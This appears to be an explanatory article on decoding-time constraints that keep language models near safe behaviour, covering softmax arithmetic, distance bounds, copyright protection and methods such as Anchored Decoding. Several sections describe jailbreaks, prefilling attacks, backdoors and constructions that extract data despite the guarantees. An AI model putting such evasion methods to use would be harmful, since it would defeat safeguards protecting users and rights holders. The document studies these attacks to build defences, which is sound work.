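# Decoding-time constraints that keep language models close to aligned behaviour, and which attacks they stop

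## How a model chooses its next word, and where a safety rule can act

Decoding-time constraints are rules that restrict or adjust a language model's output as the model generates it. They act on the model's probabilities for each small piece of text, and leave its parameters (the numbers set by training) unchanged. Developers use these rules to keep output in a valid format and to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted text or giving harmful replies, including when a user tries to trick it into giving them. What the rules can do depends on how a model produces text.

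### From tokens to a reply

Before a model sees any text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, each a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model computes one number for every token in that vocabulary, its logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit s(v) and divides by the total over the vocabulary:

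p(v) = e^s(v) / Σ e^s(u), with the sum running over every token u

The result is the next-token distribution, a probability for every possible next token.

Suppose someone asks for detailed instructions for breaking into a house. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, put this request to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a chat model from Meta, and it refused. To keep the arithmetic small, pretend that a reply can open with only two tokens, "Sure", which begins an answer, and "Sorry", which begins a refusal. If the model gives "Sorry" a logit of 2.2 and "Sure" a logit of 0, softmax yields probabilities of about 0.9 and 0.1. (These figures, and those built on them below, are invented.)

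Decoding is the procedure that turns such distributions into text. The survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes two basic methods. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "Sorry". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so one reply in ten would open with "Sure". A setting called temperature, T, adjusts how random the draw is by dividing every logit by T before softmax. At T = 2 the probability of "Sure" rises from 0.1 to 0.25, and at T = 0.5 it falls to about 0.01. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across seven models that anyone can download, sampling at T = 2 preserved on average 91.9% of the refusals given under greedy decoding.

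After each choice the new token joins the text, and the model computes a fresh distribution that takes it into account. The probability of a whole reply y to a prompt x is therefore a product of next-token probabilities:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Early tokens strongly affect the rest of a reply because the model tends to continue as it began. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, gave two Llama models 256 harmful requests, each with a ready-made refusal and a ready-made harmful answer, and recorded the probability that the models assigned to each successive token. For both refusals and harmful answers, the probability rose steeply over the first few positions and then stayed high. If, in the example, replies that open with "Sure" are harmful 95% of the time and replies that open with "Sorry" are harmful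 1% of the time, the overall chance of harm is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.104. Nearly all of that comes from replies that open with "Sure".

### What alignment training changes

A base model, trained only to predict text, will often answer a harmful request as readily as any other. Alignment training shifts its next-word probabilities. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) describes the usual method as fine-tuning the model on example replies to instructions and training it on preferences between replies, until it follows ordinary instructions and refuses requests that break the developer's policy. In tests by Qi and colleagues, with GPT-4 as the judge, the base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions, and the aligned chat version gave none. The chat version began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and much of what alignment training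 changes lies in those first few tokens.

Making refusals likely does not make harmful replies impossible, and the mathematics of preference training shows why. In its standard form, training looks for a model that earns a high reward r from a scoring function, less a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting model p. Welleck and colleagues give the known solution:

q(y | x) = p(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

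where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Treat the first token as the whole reply, and let the base model give "Sure" 0.8 and "Sorry" 0.2. If the reward for "Sorry" exceeds the reward for "Sure" by 3.6β, the odds in favour of "Sorry" grow by a factor of e^3.6, about 37, which takes them from one in four to roughly nine to one. That is the 0.9 and 0.1 of the aligned model above. A larger reward would push "Sure" lower still, but e to any finite power is positive, so a reply that was possible before training stays possible after it. Real training only approximates this solution. Softmax has the same property on its own, though, since it too gives every token with a finite logit some probability.

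Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how likely aligned models still are to give harmful replies. They took 313 harmful requests that contained no trickery and sampled 10,000 replies to each from each of five models. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests, but for 74.0% of them at least one of the 10,000 samples was harmful. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the shares were 0.3% and 17.9%. The true figures may be somewhat lower, because an automatic judge rated the replies, and even occasional errors can produce a false positive among 10,000 samples. The models are also small, and the results may not hold for the largest ones. But the share rose with repeated sampling in all five models. This matters at scale, because a harmful reply with a probability of one in a million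 will occur about once a day in a service that handles a million such queries daily.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with only 100 replies per request from an older Llama model. It describes the effect of training as "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion".

### Attacks, and how researchers count them

A jailbreak is an input built to make a model give a reply that it was trained to refuse. Some jailbreaks wrap the request in a story or translate it into a rare language. Others append a string of odd-looking tokens that a search program has found to work. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) examined the next-token distribution of Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, under an attack of this last kind. "Sure" had by far the highest probability, but "I", "Sorry" and "As", the usual openings of a refusal,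 were still among the top candidates. In the two-token example, suppose the jailbreak raises "Sure" from 0.1 to 0.8 and so lowers "Sorry" to 0.2. The refusal is now unlikely, but a decoding rule can still select it.

Prefilling is a more direct attack, in which the attacker fixes the opening tokens of the model's reply and the model continues from them. If the reply already starts with "Sure", the model no longer chooses the first word, and the chance of harm in the example rises from 0.104 to 0.95. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the attack requires control over the start of the reply. Someone typing into an ordinary chat window doesn't have that control, but anyone who runs a downloaded model does, and Qi and colleagues noted in 2024 that Anthropic offered prefilling as a feature for steering Claude. When they prefilled aligned models with more and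 more tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful replies rose quickly from near zero to over 50%.

Researchers usually report the strength of an attack, or the weakness of a defence, as an attack success rate: the share of attack attempts that yield a harmful reply, according to a stated judge. Two choices hide in that number. One is how many tries count as a single attempt. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

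1 − (1 − p)^K

so the aligned model of the example, with its 0.104 chance of harm and no jailbreak at all, would fail within ten tries about two times in three. The judge matters at least as much. Nguyen and colleagues scored translation into rare languages at 96.0% when every reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, and at 2.7% when a language model checked whether the reply gave specific and convincing help. Many of the supposed successes were the model translating the request back into English. An attack success rate without its judge and its number of tries is close to meaningless, and rates from different papers are rarely comparable.

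A defence can also fail through over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests, such as a question from someone locked out of their own house. A rule that made every reply consist only of the word "Sorry" would bring the attack success rate to zero, but it would also make the model useless. Test sets such as XSTest therefore include harmless prompts that look dangerous. A low attack success rate is little evidence of a good defence unless the over-refusal rate is reported too.

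### Removing tokens and reweighting them

At each step a decoding rule receives the next-token distribution and hands back an altered one. It can do two things to it.

A safety rule can remove tokens by setting their probability to zero and scaling up the rest to add up to one. If a rule removes "Sure" from the jailbroken distribution, "Sorry" goes from 0.2 to 1. Common sampling methods already remove tokens to improve quality, for instance by keeping only the k most probable ones. Grammar constraints remove any token that would break a required format, such as a valid phone number. A removed token never appears, however often anyone asks. But "Sure" is not harmful in itself, and banning it would not prevent the same instructions from beginning with "First". The ban would also spoil the opening of many innocent replies.

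A rule can instead reweight the tokens, multiplying each one's probability by some positive factor and then rescaling. If a rule multiplies the weight of "Sorry" by ten, its probability in the jailbroken model rises from 0.2 to about 0.71, and the other token's falls from 0.8 to about 0.29. Reweighting interferes less with harmless replies because it can favour a refusal without forbidding anything, but it also leaves every harmful reply some probability, just as training does. Many practical methods remove the least plausible tokens and reweight the others.

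Both operations need access to the next-token distribution. Welleck and colleagues observe that commercial interfaces increasingly withhold it. For most closed models, therefore, only the provider can apply such a rule.

Retraining also aims for safer text, but it does so by changing the model's parameters, so decoding can stay the same. It adds no computation per reply, but repeating it takes a lot of resources, and according to *Safety Context Injection* (2026) it may not keep up with new jailbreaks. A decoding rule can be switched on in a day and adjusted with a single number. However, *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) notes that decoding-time methods often add computation to every reply and make the model less useful.

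Output filters check the finished reply and either pass it or block it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes systems that combine safety-trained models with filters on input and output as increasingly common. Because a filter has the whole reply, it can distinguish "Sure, here is how to force the lock" from "Sure, I can explain why I won't help with that". A decoding rule at the first step has only "Sure", which could begin either reply. However, the decoding rule can steer a reply toward safety as it is being generated, instead of discarding it at the end. The distinction between the two methods is not sharp, since some filters score the text as it streams out and stop it midway.

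### Two ways to say what is safe

A rule that removes or reweights tokens needs a standard, which can be another model. The developer picks a reference model it considers safe and requires the output distribution to stay close to that model's. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, used this idea to limit copying. A model that was not trained on a certain book can reproduce it only by accident, so a capable model that stays close to it should rarely reproduce the book either. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, turned the idea into a token-by-token procedure. The developer doesn't have to define what a harmful or infringing text looks like, but the protection depends on the reference model being safe.

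The other standard is a score. Some function r rates a reply, or the part of it written so far, for safety. Methods that score whole replies write several and keep the best. Those that score each token add the rating, with a weight w, to the log-probability of the token, in the form that *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) sets out:

new probability of v ∝ p(v) · e^(w · r(v))

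With a score of 1 for "Sorry", 0 for "Sure" and w = 3.6, the jailbroken probabilities of 0.8 for "Sure" and 0.2 for "Sorry" return to roughly 0.1 and 0.9. This is the formula for preference training, applied at each step while the parameters stay frozen. A score can express what a developer wants more directly than a reference model can, provided that the score is accurate on unfinished text and the attack that jailbroke the model does not also make the score wrong.

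### Measuring closeness

The definitions below measure how close a model's output distribution, p, is to the reference model's, r. They apply to both single tokens and whole replies, and the first two are in bits when logarithms are base 2. As an example, suppose the jailbroken model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.8 and "Sorry" 0.2, while the reference model, shown the same prompt, gives them 0.1 and 0.9.

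KL divergence is the average, over the output distribution, of the log ratio between the two probabilities:

KL(p ‖ r) = Σ p(y) · log₂( p(y) / r(y) )

"Sure" is eight times as likely under p as under r, a log ratio of 3. For "Sorry" the log ratio is about −2.17. The average is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 2.17, or about 1.97 bits. Swapping p and r changes the result to 1.65 bits. This asymmetry is one reason the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cautions that KL divergence is not a true distance, although people in the field call it one.

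Max divergence takes the largest log ratio instead of the average:

D_max(p ‖ r) = max over y of log₂( p(y) / r(y) )

Here that is the 3 bits for "Sure". Both measures become infinite if the output can contain something to which the reference model gives zero probability, which does not normally happen with ordinary softmax models.

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

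TV(p, r) = ½ · Σ | p(y) − r(y) |

In the example, the total variation distance is ½ × (0.7 + 0.7) = 0.7. It always lies between 0 and 1 and equals the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event.

The three can differ sharply for rare outputs. In the second row of this table, the reference model almost never produces "Sure", and the output distribution makes it sixteen times as likely, though still rare.

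| "Sure" under p | "Sure" under r | KL divergence | Max divergence | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.97 bits | 3 bits | 0.7 |
| 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.04 bits | 4 bits | 0.015 |

The two distributions in the second pair are nearly identical by KL divergence and total variation, but max divergence puts them further apart than those in the first pair. A developer who worries that a harmful reply could go from appearing once in a thousand requests to sixteen times in a thousand has reason to prefer max divergence, the stricter measure.

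## What a distance limit guarantees

Suppose a developer keeps a model close to a reference model, and let B be any set of replies the developer doesn't want. On a given prompt, let q be the probability that the reference model's reply is in B, and let a be the probability that the constrained model's reply is in B. Each of the three measures of closeness gives an upper limit on a in terms of q. These limits hold for every choice of B, so nobody has to list the unwanted replies.

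### Three bounds

If the max divergence is at most k bits, no reply is more than 2^k times as likely under the constrained model as under the reference model. Adding up the probabilities of all the replies in B gives

a ≤ 2^k · q

That is the whole proof, and it appears in the 2023 paper by Vyas and colleagues.

KL divergence takes more work, because it limits only an average. Sort all replies into two boxes, those in B and the rest. Merging outcomes like this can never increase KL divergence (statisticians call this the data processing inequality), so a limit of K bits on whole replies also applies to the two boxes:

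a · log₂(a/q) + (1 − a) · log₂((1 − a)/(1 − q)) ≤ K

The left side equals a · log₂(1/q), plus (1 − a) · log₂(1/(1 − q)), minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability a. The middle term is never negative and the entropy of a coin is never more than 1 bit, so a · log₂(1/q) − 1 ≤ K. Rearranged, this is

a ≤ (K + 1) / log₂(1/q)

Total variation distance needs no derivation. By definition, no set of replies can differ in probability by more than the distance, so a limit of d means

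a ≤ q + d

If the limit is 5 bits and the reference model has a 2^−40 chance (about one in a trillion) of giving any reply from a certain set, max divergence limits the constrained model's chance of giving one to at most 2^−35, about 3 in 100 billion. Under KL divergence, the bound is 6/40, or 15%.

A sharper proof would not close this gap. Solving the two-box inequality exactly gives about 14%, and a model can reach that figure. Such a model takes the reference model's probabilities, scales up the bad replies until they total 0.14, and scales down everything else to compensate. The log ratio is then about 37 bits for the bad replies and slightly below zero for the others, which averages to 5 bits. The model behaves badly about one time in seven and normally otherwise, and a KL limit of 5 bits does not exclude it.

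Vyas and colleagues show that a KL limit works nearly as well as a limit on max divergence if the log ratio rarely strays far from its average. If the log ratio stays within a fraction ε of its average, except with probability δ, then a is at most 2^((1+ε)K) · q + δ. The developer therefore needs evidence that the log ratio rarely spikes, and one would expect a spike when a model recites something from memory.

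A limit on total variation has a different weakness, because its bound on the probability of a bad reply never falls below d, however unlikely bad replies are under the reference model. Vyas and colleagues give the example of two models at a distance of 0.01 that differ only in verbatim copying. Losing 1% in quality may be tolerable, but copying a protected text 1% of the time probably is not.

### When the limit is empty

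These guarantees depend on q being small, and q depends on the prompt. If someone finds a prompt on which the reference model itself misbehaves one time in ten (q = 0.1), the formula for max divergence gives a limit of 2^5 × 0.1 = 3.2, which rules nothing out because no probability exceeds 1. The table adds a total variation limit of 0.15 for comparison.

| Limit | Highest chance of a bad reply if q = 2^−40 | If q = 0.1 |
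|---|---|---|
| Max divergence, 5 bits | 3 in 100 billion | no limit |
| KL divergence, 5 bits | 15% | no limit |
| Total variation, 0.15 | 15% | 25% |

Vijayavallabh (2026), in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, proved that a budget stops giving any protection once it reaches log₂(1/q), called the surprisal of the bad set. This holds whether the developer measures the budget by KL divergence, max divergence or any of a family of measures between them. The surprisal is 40 bits in the first case and 3.3 bits in the second. A model that gives only bad replies, in the same proportions as the reference model would, makes each of them 1/q times as likely as before. Every reply then has a log ratio of log₂(1/q), so the average (KL divergence) and the maximum (max divergence) both equal the surprisal, and a budget of that size allows this model even though it misbehaves every time.

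Below the threshold, the max-divergence bound shrinks exponentially as the margin grows, while the KL bound shrinks only in proportion to the budget. With a KL budget of half the bad reply's surprisal, that reply can still appear about half the time.

### Allowances add up over a reply

Decoding rules work token by token, so the developer usually sets an allowance per token. If each next-token probability can be at most 2^0.1 times the reference model's, the probability of a 500-token reply can be up to 2^50 times the reference model's. An allowance of 0.1 bit per token is therefore a budget of 50 bits over those 500 tokens. KL divergence also adds up, because the divergence between two distributions over whole replies is the sum of the expected divergences at each step. Anchored Decoding (He et al.) uses this fact to turn a per-token allowance into a budget for the whole reply.

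A factor of 2^50 is about a quadrillion, but it may be small compared with the improbability of a single long string, because the string's surprisal grows with every token. Vijayavallabh measured this surprisal for 758 passages of 64 tokens from protected works, using a reference model trained without them. The median was 204.8 nats (units based on the natural logarithm), or about 295 bits, which is 4.6 bits per token. At that rate, a 500-token passage has a surprisal of about 2,300 bits. Under max divergence, a budget of 50 bits limits the chance of reciting it to 2^−2,250, which is effectively zero.

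Under KL divergence, the same budget gives a bound of 51/2,300, or about 2%. The bound is barely lower for longer passages, because the budget and the surprisal grow together. It is weaker for short passages inside long replies. If unused budget carries over to later tokens, as in Anchored Decoding, all 50 bits could go to one 50-token stretch with a surprisal of about 230 bits, which raises the KL bound to 22%.

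Real budgets can be much larger than 0.1 bit per token. Vijayavallabh points out that at a setting of 3 nats per token, which He and colleagues use, a 200-token reply has a budget of 600 nats. That exceeds the surprisal of any of the 758 passages, so the guarantee no longer rules out the model copying them, though the model may not do so.

Unlike a memorised string, a harmful idea can be expressed in many ways. Any particular wording of a set of dangerous instructions may be as improbable as a passage from a novel, but the instructions are harmful in any wording, so q is the sum of the probabilities of all of them. If each wording has probability 2^−1,000 and 2^990 wordings would serve, the idea has probability 2^−10, or about one in a thousand. Writing the instructions out at greater length does not make the idea less probable.

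Such figures seem realistic. Angell and colleagues sampled an aligned Llama model 10,000 times per request, and most plain harmful requests drew at least one harmful reply. A chance of one in 10,000 is a surprisal of about 13 bits. If that model were the reference, an allowance of 0.1 bit per token would use up this margin in roughly 130 tokens, and the rest of the reply would have no guarantee.

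A developer can fix the total KL budget without limiting the reply's length, but the reply then has to follow the reference model almost everywhere. Vijayavallabh proves that under a total budget of K, the expected number of steps at which the two models differ by more than ε is at most K/ε. With a total budget of 5 bits, a 500-token reply can differ from the reference model by more than 0.1 bit at no more than 50 tokens on average.

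A developer can also keep whole replies within a small divergence limit by drawing n complete replies from the reference model and serving one of them, chosen by any rule. A reply can be served only if it was drawn, and the chance of that is at most n times its probability in a single draw. The max divergence is therefore at most log₂ n, which is 6 bits for 64 draws, regardless of the replies' length. But every word comes from the reference model, and Vijayavallabh found that choosing among draws does not help with a task that the reference model cannot do, so the method improves a weak safe model but does not make a strong unsafe one safe.

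### Where the guarantee came from

The idea of bounding a model's behaviour by its distance from a safe model comes from copyright law. To prove infringement in the United States, a plaintiff must show that the defendant had access to the work and that the result is substantially similar to it, so two poets who independently write the same poem do not infringe. Vyas and colleagues formalised the access requirement as near access-freeness. For each protected work C, they assume a safe model trained without access to C. A model is k-near access-free if, on every prompt and for every protected work, its output distribution is within k bits of the corresponding safe model's.

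The chance that the safe model reproduces C by accident should shrink exponentially with the length of C. The constrained model's chance of copying C is at most 2^k · q, so it should rarely copy C either.

Training a separate safe model for every protected work would be far too expensive, so Vyas and colleagues split the training data in two and train one model on each half. If each work appears in only one half, one of the two models has never seen it. The combined model gives each reply the smaller of the two models' probabilities, and the resulting values are rescaled to add up to one. A passage that only one model has memorised is nearly impossible under the other, so the combined model almost never produces it.

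Suppose each model recites its own memorised text half the time and the two otherwise agree completely. The combined model then recites neither text and is exactly 1 bit from each original. In general, the distance is at most log₂(1/(1 − d)), where d is the total variation distance between the two original models on that prompt. The developer does not choose this bound, which depends on the prompt and grows without limit as the overlap between the two models' outputs approaches zero.

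Segal, Elovici and Shabtai (2026), in *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility*, measured how large the bound gets when models have memorised a small dataset. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on separate sets of 3,000 mathematics abstracts, with 50 passes over the data to encourage memorisation. For the worst 1% of prompts, the bound allowed a single next token to be at least 100,000 times as likely as under one of the two models.

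They also attacked the combined model directly. After training on invented names paired with ten-digit identity numbers, an unprotected model output the complete number for 73% of the names. The smaller-of-two rule reduced this to 15%, and a variant based on KL divergence reduced it to 34%. This protection is far weaker than the word "provable" might suggest. Their own version, which cancels all but a few of the changes that fine-tuning made to the token probabilities, reduced the figure to below 0.1%.

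### Two ways to copy without breaking the rule

In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Cohen (2026) proved that near access-freeness can hold while users recover training data word for word. One construction uses many prompts. It represents the training data as a long string of bits, and its safe model ignores the prompt and returns random bits, so the safe model's output doesn't depend on the training data.

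Under a limit of k = 5, a model could answer the prompt "1" with the first five bits of a dataset, "6" with the next five, and so on. The safe model gives any particular five bits with probability 1/32 and the new model gives the correct five with probability 1, so the base-2 log ratio is 5 and the new model obeys the limit on every prompt. A user who continues this sequence of prompts obtains the entire dataset without knowing anything about it beforehand.

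Making k small only slows this down. For k = 0.1, Cohen has the model return one bit at a time, and each bit is correct about 53.6% of the time, slightly better than chance. The user asks for the same bit repeatedly and takes the majority answer. By standard coin-toss statistics, 2,000 repetitions bring the chance of error on any one bit below one in a thousand.

The limit applies to each reply separately, but a user can combine replies. How much this matters depends on whether a single reply can do the harm. If it can, the chance that such a reply appears in m requests is at most m · 2^k · q. In the example with 5 bits and q = 2^−40, this bound reaches about 3% after a billion requests.

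If the user can assemble the harm from pieces, the allowances for m replies at k bits each add up to m · k bits, just as they do over tokens. Eight replies at 5 bits each exhaust a surprisal of 40 bits. Vijayavallabh calculates that even the economical method of choosing among 64 draws keeps its guarantee for a typical 50-token passage for only 38 requests if the passage is leaked in pieces. Without some way to vet the rule that picks the reply, all users who might pool their results would have to share that limit.

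Cohen's other construction needs only one prompt, but that prompt must depend on the data. Copyright protects a work's expression but not its ideas, so a user may describe the ideas of a children's book and ask for something similar. In the construction, the training procedure secretly stores every work under a description of its ideas, and the model returns the stored work whenever a prompt matches that description.

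The model that saw the book returns it with probability 1 and gives every other text probability 0. The model that did not see it gives the book a tiny but positive probability. The smaller-of-two rule takes the lower probability for each text, which is zero for everything except the book, so after rescaling the combined model recites the book with certainty. This is consistent with the theorem, because the distance it allows on this prompt is the surprisal of the book under the model that never saw it. That might be hundreds of bits, which is too loose a limit to prevent copying on the prompt where protection is needed.

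No sensible developer would train a model like that, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in many natural settings. The proofs show only that the definition is not enough by itself. There is some evidence that ordinary models can fail in similar ways. Cohen discusses an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on an image generator protected by a related method. When they used the original caption of a target image as the prompt, they obtained an infringing picture 0.40% of the time in one try and 13.64% after repeated tries. Optimised prompts raised these rates to 8.52% and 77.36%. Their implementation differs from the method that Vyas and colleagues analysed, so the result is strong but not conclusive evidence of a weakness.

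### The clean-room reply

Cohen's alternative depends on what the user does. Any model that follows instructions will copy a text if a user pastes it in and asks for it back, but the user is then to blame. A reasonable guarantee would therefore protect users who do nothing to cause copying. The idea comes from clean-room design, in which engineers build their own version of a rival's product from a description of what it does, without seeing the product.

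Cohen formalizes this by imagining, for each protected work C, the same user working with two models. The first is the real model, and the second comes from the same training procedure run on data without C or anything derived from it. A user is β-blameless if, for every protected work C, including works that were never in the data, the user's chance of producing something similar to C with the second model is at most β. Training is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user has a probability of at most κ of copying any protected work with the real model.

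The definition closes both gaps because it covers the whole interaction, including any number of prompts and any outside knowledge the user has. In the counting construction, for example, the user would recover a work from the real model but not from a model trained without that work.

Cohen then shows that one known technique meets the definition. Training is differentially private, with parameters ε and δ, if adding or removing one item of data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, plus δ. Assume also that no protected work has left traces in more than one item of the dataset. Removing a work then means removing at most one item, so a user's chance of copying it grows by at most that factor. Adding up over the N protected works in the data gives

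κ = (e^ε · N + 1) · β + N · δ

With ε = 5, N = 20,000 and a negligible δ, the multiplier is about 3 million. A user whose β is one in a billion has a risk of at most 0.3%, but at one in a million the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user can achieve a β in this range, but concedes that nobody can check it. The condition on the data looks feasible for tens of thousands of items but hopeless for the vast collections used to train large models. The technique also applies during training, so a developer can't add it afterwards as a decoding rule.

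### What carries over to safety

The three bounds do not depend on B containing copies of something, so they apply unchanged to harmful replies. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) build a safety method on this in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*. The method uses several models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, but it does not require knowing which. In each round, it picks a model at random, draws a reply from it, and computes the probability that each model assigns to that reply. It accepts the reply with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these values divided by the average of all of them. If it has accepted no reply after R rounds, it gives no answer.

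In any one round, the probability of returning a given reply is at most the average probability the safe models assign to it. The risk over all R rounds is therefore at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, for any definition of harm.

Kalai and colleagues tested this with three image generators, one of which hid a credit card number in every picture. Picking a generator at random leaks the number a third of the time. Their procedure never leaked it in 30 trials. It declined to answer in 37% of them with R = 1 and in none with R = 4. The test used only 30 trials and a crude attack, and they present it as a check that the mechanism works, not as a benchmark. They expect long texts to be a serious obstacle, because even harmless language models overlap so little that the procedure might rarely answer.

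They also think the method suits backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model) better than jailbreaks. To defeat it, an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in several models, whereas one jailbreak often works on many models. In the bounds, q stays tiny when only one model has the backdoor, but a jailbreak that transfers makes q large.

The reason for expecting q to be small is much weaker for safety than for copyright. A model that has never seen a novel has almost no chance of writing it, but a model that has never seen instructions for a crime may still work them out, and it can express them in many ways. Near access-freeness deliberately does not restrict ideas, following copyright law, but in safety the idea is usually the dangerous part. The argument still holds for secrets that are one exact string, such as a password or an identity number, if the string is long enough to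 exceed the budget.

Copyright and safety also differ in how they treat a user who deliberately elicits the output. Vyas and colleagues consider the prompt "print the following text", followed by the text itself. The safe model complies, so q is close to 1 and the guarantee gives no protection. They regard this as reasonable, since nobody blames a word processor for what people paste into it. Cohen's framework likewise protects only users who are not trying to copy. A safety rule has to hold against people who are trying as hard as they can to break it, and they will look for prompts that make q large.

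One remedy is to hide the prompt from the reference model. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, do this to keep a chatbot on its assigned topic. They train a small reference model only on text about that topic. The main model writes a reply y of N tokens, and the system accepts it if the log ratio between the main model's probability and the reference model's, r(y), is at most k bits per token. It allows up to T attempts and then declines. Whatever the prompt x, this gives

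p(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · r(y)

Since r(y) does not depend on x, no jailbreak, known or future, can raise the right-hand side. In a medical test and two others, Emde and colleagues set k so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic replies. The bound was then below one in 10 billion for 95% of the off-topic samples. On a set of medical questions, the main model alone scored 73.4%. Requiring a bound of one in 100,000 on every off-topic sample reduced the score to 66.7%, and the stricter requirement of one in 10 billion reduced it to 47.7%.

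However, these bounds apply to individual strings. Limiting the chance of any off-topic reply would require adding up the bounds for every forbidden wording, which Emde and colleagues say is intractable. A reference model that is not given the question cannot assess whether an answer fits it. For example, "Once a year" is a reasonable answer to how often someone should file a tax return, but not to how often they should shower. The model may also fail to distinguish a sentence from its opposite, so false and dangerous medical advice could pass if it is phrased like the rest of the medical text.

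## Holding a capable model within a budget of a safe one

A distance limit does not specify how the constrained model should behave within it. Anchored Decoding, by He and colleagues, is the most complete working method for deciding this. It pairs a capable main model, which may have memorised copyrighted books, with a much weaker reference model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. The developer sets a total budget, K, for the KL divergence between the output and the reference model, and the method follows the main model as closely as the budget allows.

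### The problem at each token

Ideally, a program would search all possible distributions over whole replies for the one nearest the main model within the budget. This is not feasible, because the number of possible replies grows exponentially with their length. He and colleagues therefore divide the budget into allowances and solve a small problem at each token. Let m be the main model's next-token distribution, r the reference model's, and k the allowance for this token. The output distribution p is the one that solves

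minimise KL(p ‖ m), subject to KL(p ‖ r) ≤ k

If m is already within k of r, the answer is m itself and the limit changes nothing. If k is zero, the answer is r. In all other cases it is a weighted geometric mean of the two:

p(v) = m(v)^w · r(v)^(1−w) / Z

Here w is a weight between 0 and 1, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

The geometric mean comes from a standard argument about optimisation under a limit. At the best p, moving a little probability from one token to another cannot bring p closer to m without taking it further from r. In terms of calculus, there is a number λ, the price of divergence from the reference model, for which

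log( p(v) / m(v) ) + λ · log( p(v) / r(v) )

has the same value for every token v. Solving for log p(v) gives a weighted average of log m(v) and log r(v), plus a constant. An average of logarithms is the logarithm of a geometric mean, and the main model's weight is w = 1/(1 + λ). The higher the price, the closer the output stays to the reference model.

One of He and colleagues' test prompts is the opening of Donna Tartt's novel *The Goldfinch*, cut off in the middle of a sentence. The main model continues with the novel's next word, "tolling", and goes on reciting, while the reference model ends the sentence with a full stop. Suppose these are the only two options. The reference model gives "tolling" 0.01 and the full stop 0.99, and the main model gives them 0.9 and 0.1 (invented figures). With equal weights, w = ½, the geometric means are

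"tolling": √(0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.095

full stop: √(0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 0.315

Rescaled to add up to one, these become about 0.232 and 0.768. The step spends

0.232 · log₂(0.232 / 0.01) + 0.768 · log₂(0.768 / 0.99) ≈ 0.77 bits

An ordinary average of the two models would give "tolling" a probability of 45.5% instead of 23% and would use 2.0 bits of the budget. The geometric mean is lower because it multiplies the probabilities, so a token stays fairly unlikely if either model gives it a very low probability.

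In practice, the program is given the allowance and must find the weight, w. The divergence from the reference model rises steadily as w goes from 0 to 1, so only one weight uses up the allowance exactly. The program finds it with Newton's method, which uses the slope of the curve to improve each guess. If a guess lands outside the remaining interval, the program halves that interval instead. It runs at most twenty rounds. For an allowance of 0.1 bit, the weight in the example is about 0.29 and "tolling" gets a probability of 6.6%. Following the main model completely would give a divergence of 5.5 bits.

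### Saving, spending and starting in debt

The same allowance at every token would waste much of the budget. At many tokens the two models nearly agree, and following the main model costs almost nothing. Anchored Decoding therefore carries unspent allowance forward. At token number t, the allowance is

k_t = max(0, t · k − spent so far − d)

where k is now the base rate per token (the total budget divided by the maximum length) and d is a deduction called the prefix debt.

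The program computes the debt from the prompt before generation starts. For each prompt token, it takes the log of the ratio of the main model's probability to the reference model's. A large positive value means the main model gave the token a much higher probability than the reference model did, which suggests that the main model was trained on the passage. The debt is the average of the five largest values, with negative ones counted as zero. A prompt taken from a famous novel starts with a large debt, so the reference model alone generates the first few tokens. He and colleagues chose this design because they found that copied stretches mostly begin near the start of a continuation.

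Suppose the base rate is 0.5 bits per token and the debt is 2 bits. The allowance is zero for the first four tokens and 0.5 bits for the fifth. If the fifth to seventeenth tokens use 0.1 bits each, the allowance at the eighteenth is 9 − 1.3 − 2 = 5.7 bits, which is enough to leave the choice between "tolling" and the full stop entirely to the main model.

The total budget K still holds. Each allowance is either zero or exactly the amount that would bring total spending up to t · k − d, so spending after t tokens never exceeds that figure, or zero while the debt lasts. Over the maximum length, spending therefore never exceeds K. This is true of every reply the procedure can produce, so it is also true of the average, which is the KL divergence over whole replies.

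However, the procedure counts each step's expected log ratio against the budget, whichever token it then draws. With equal weights, it counts 0.77 bits even when it draws "tolling", whose own log ratio is 4.5 bits. A reply containing a run of such tokens can therefore be more likely than under the reference model by much more than K bits, without breaking the KL limit.

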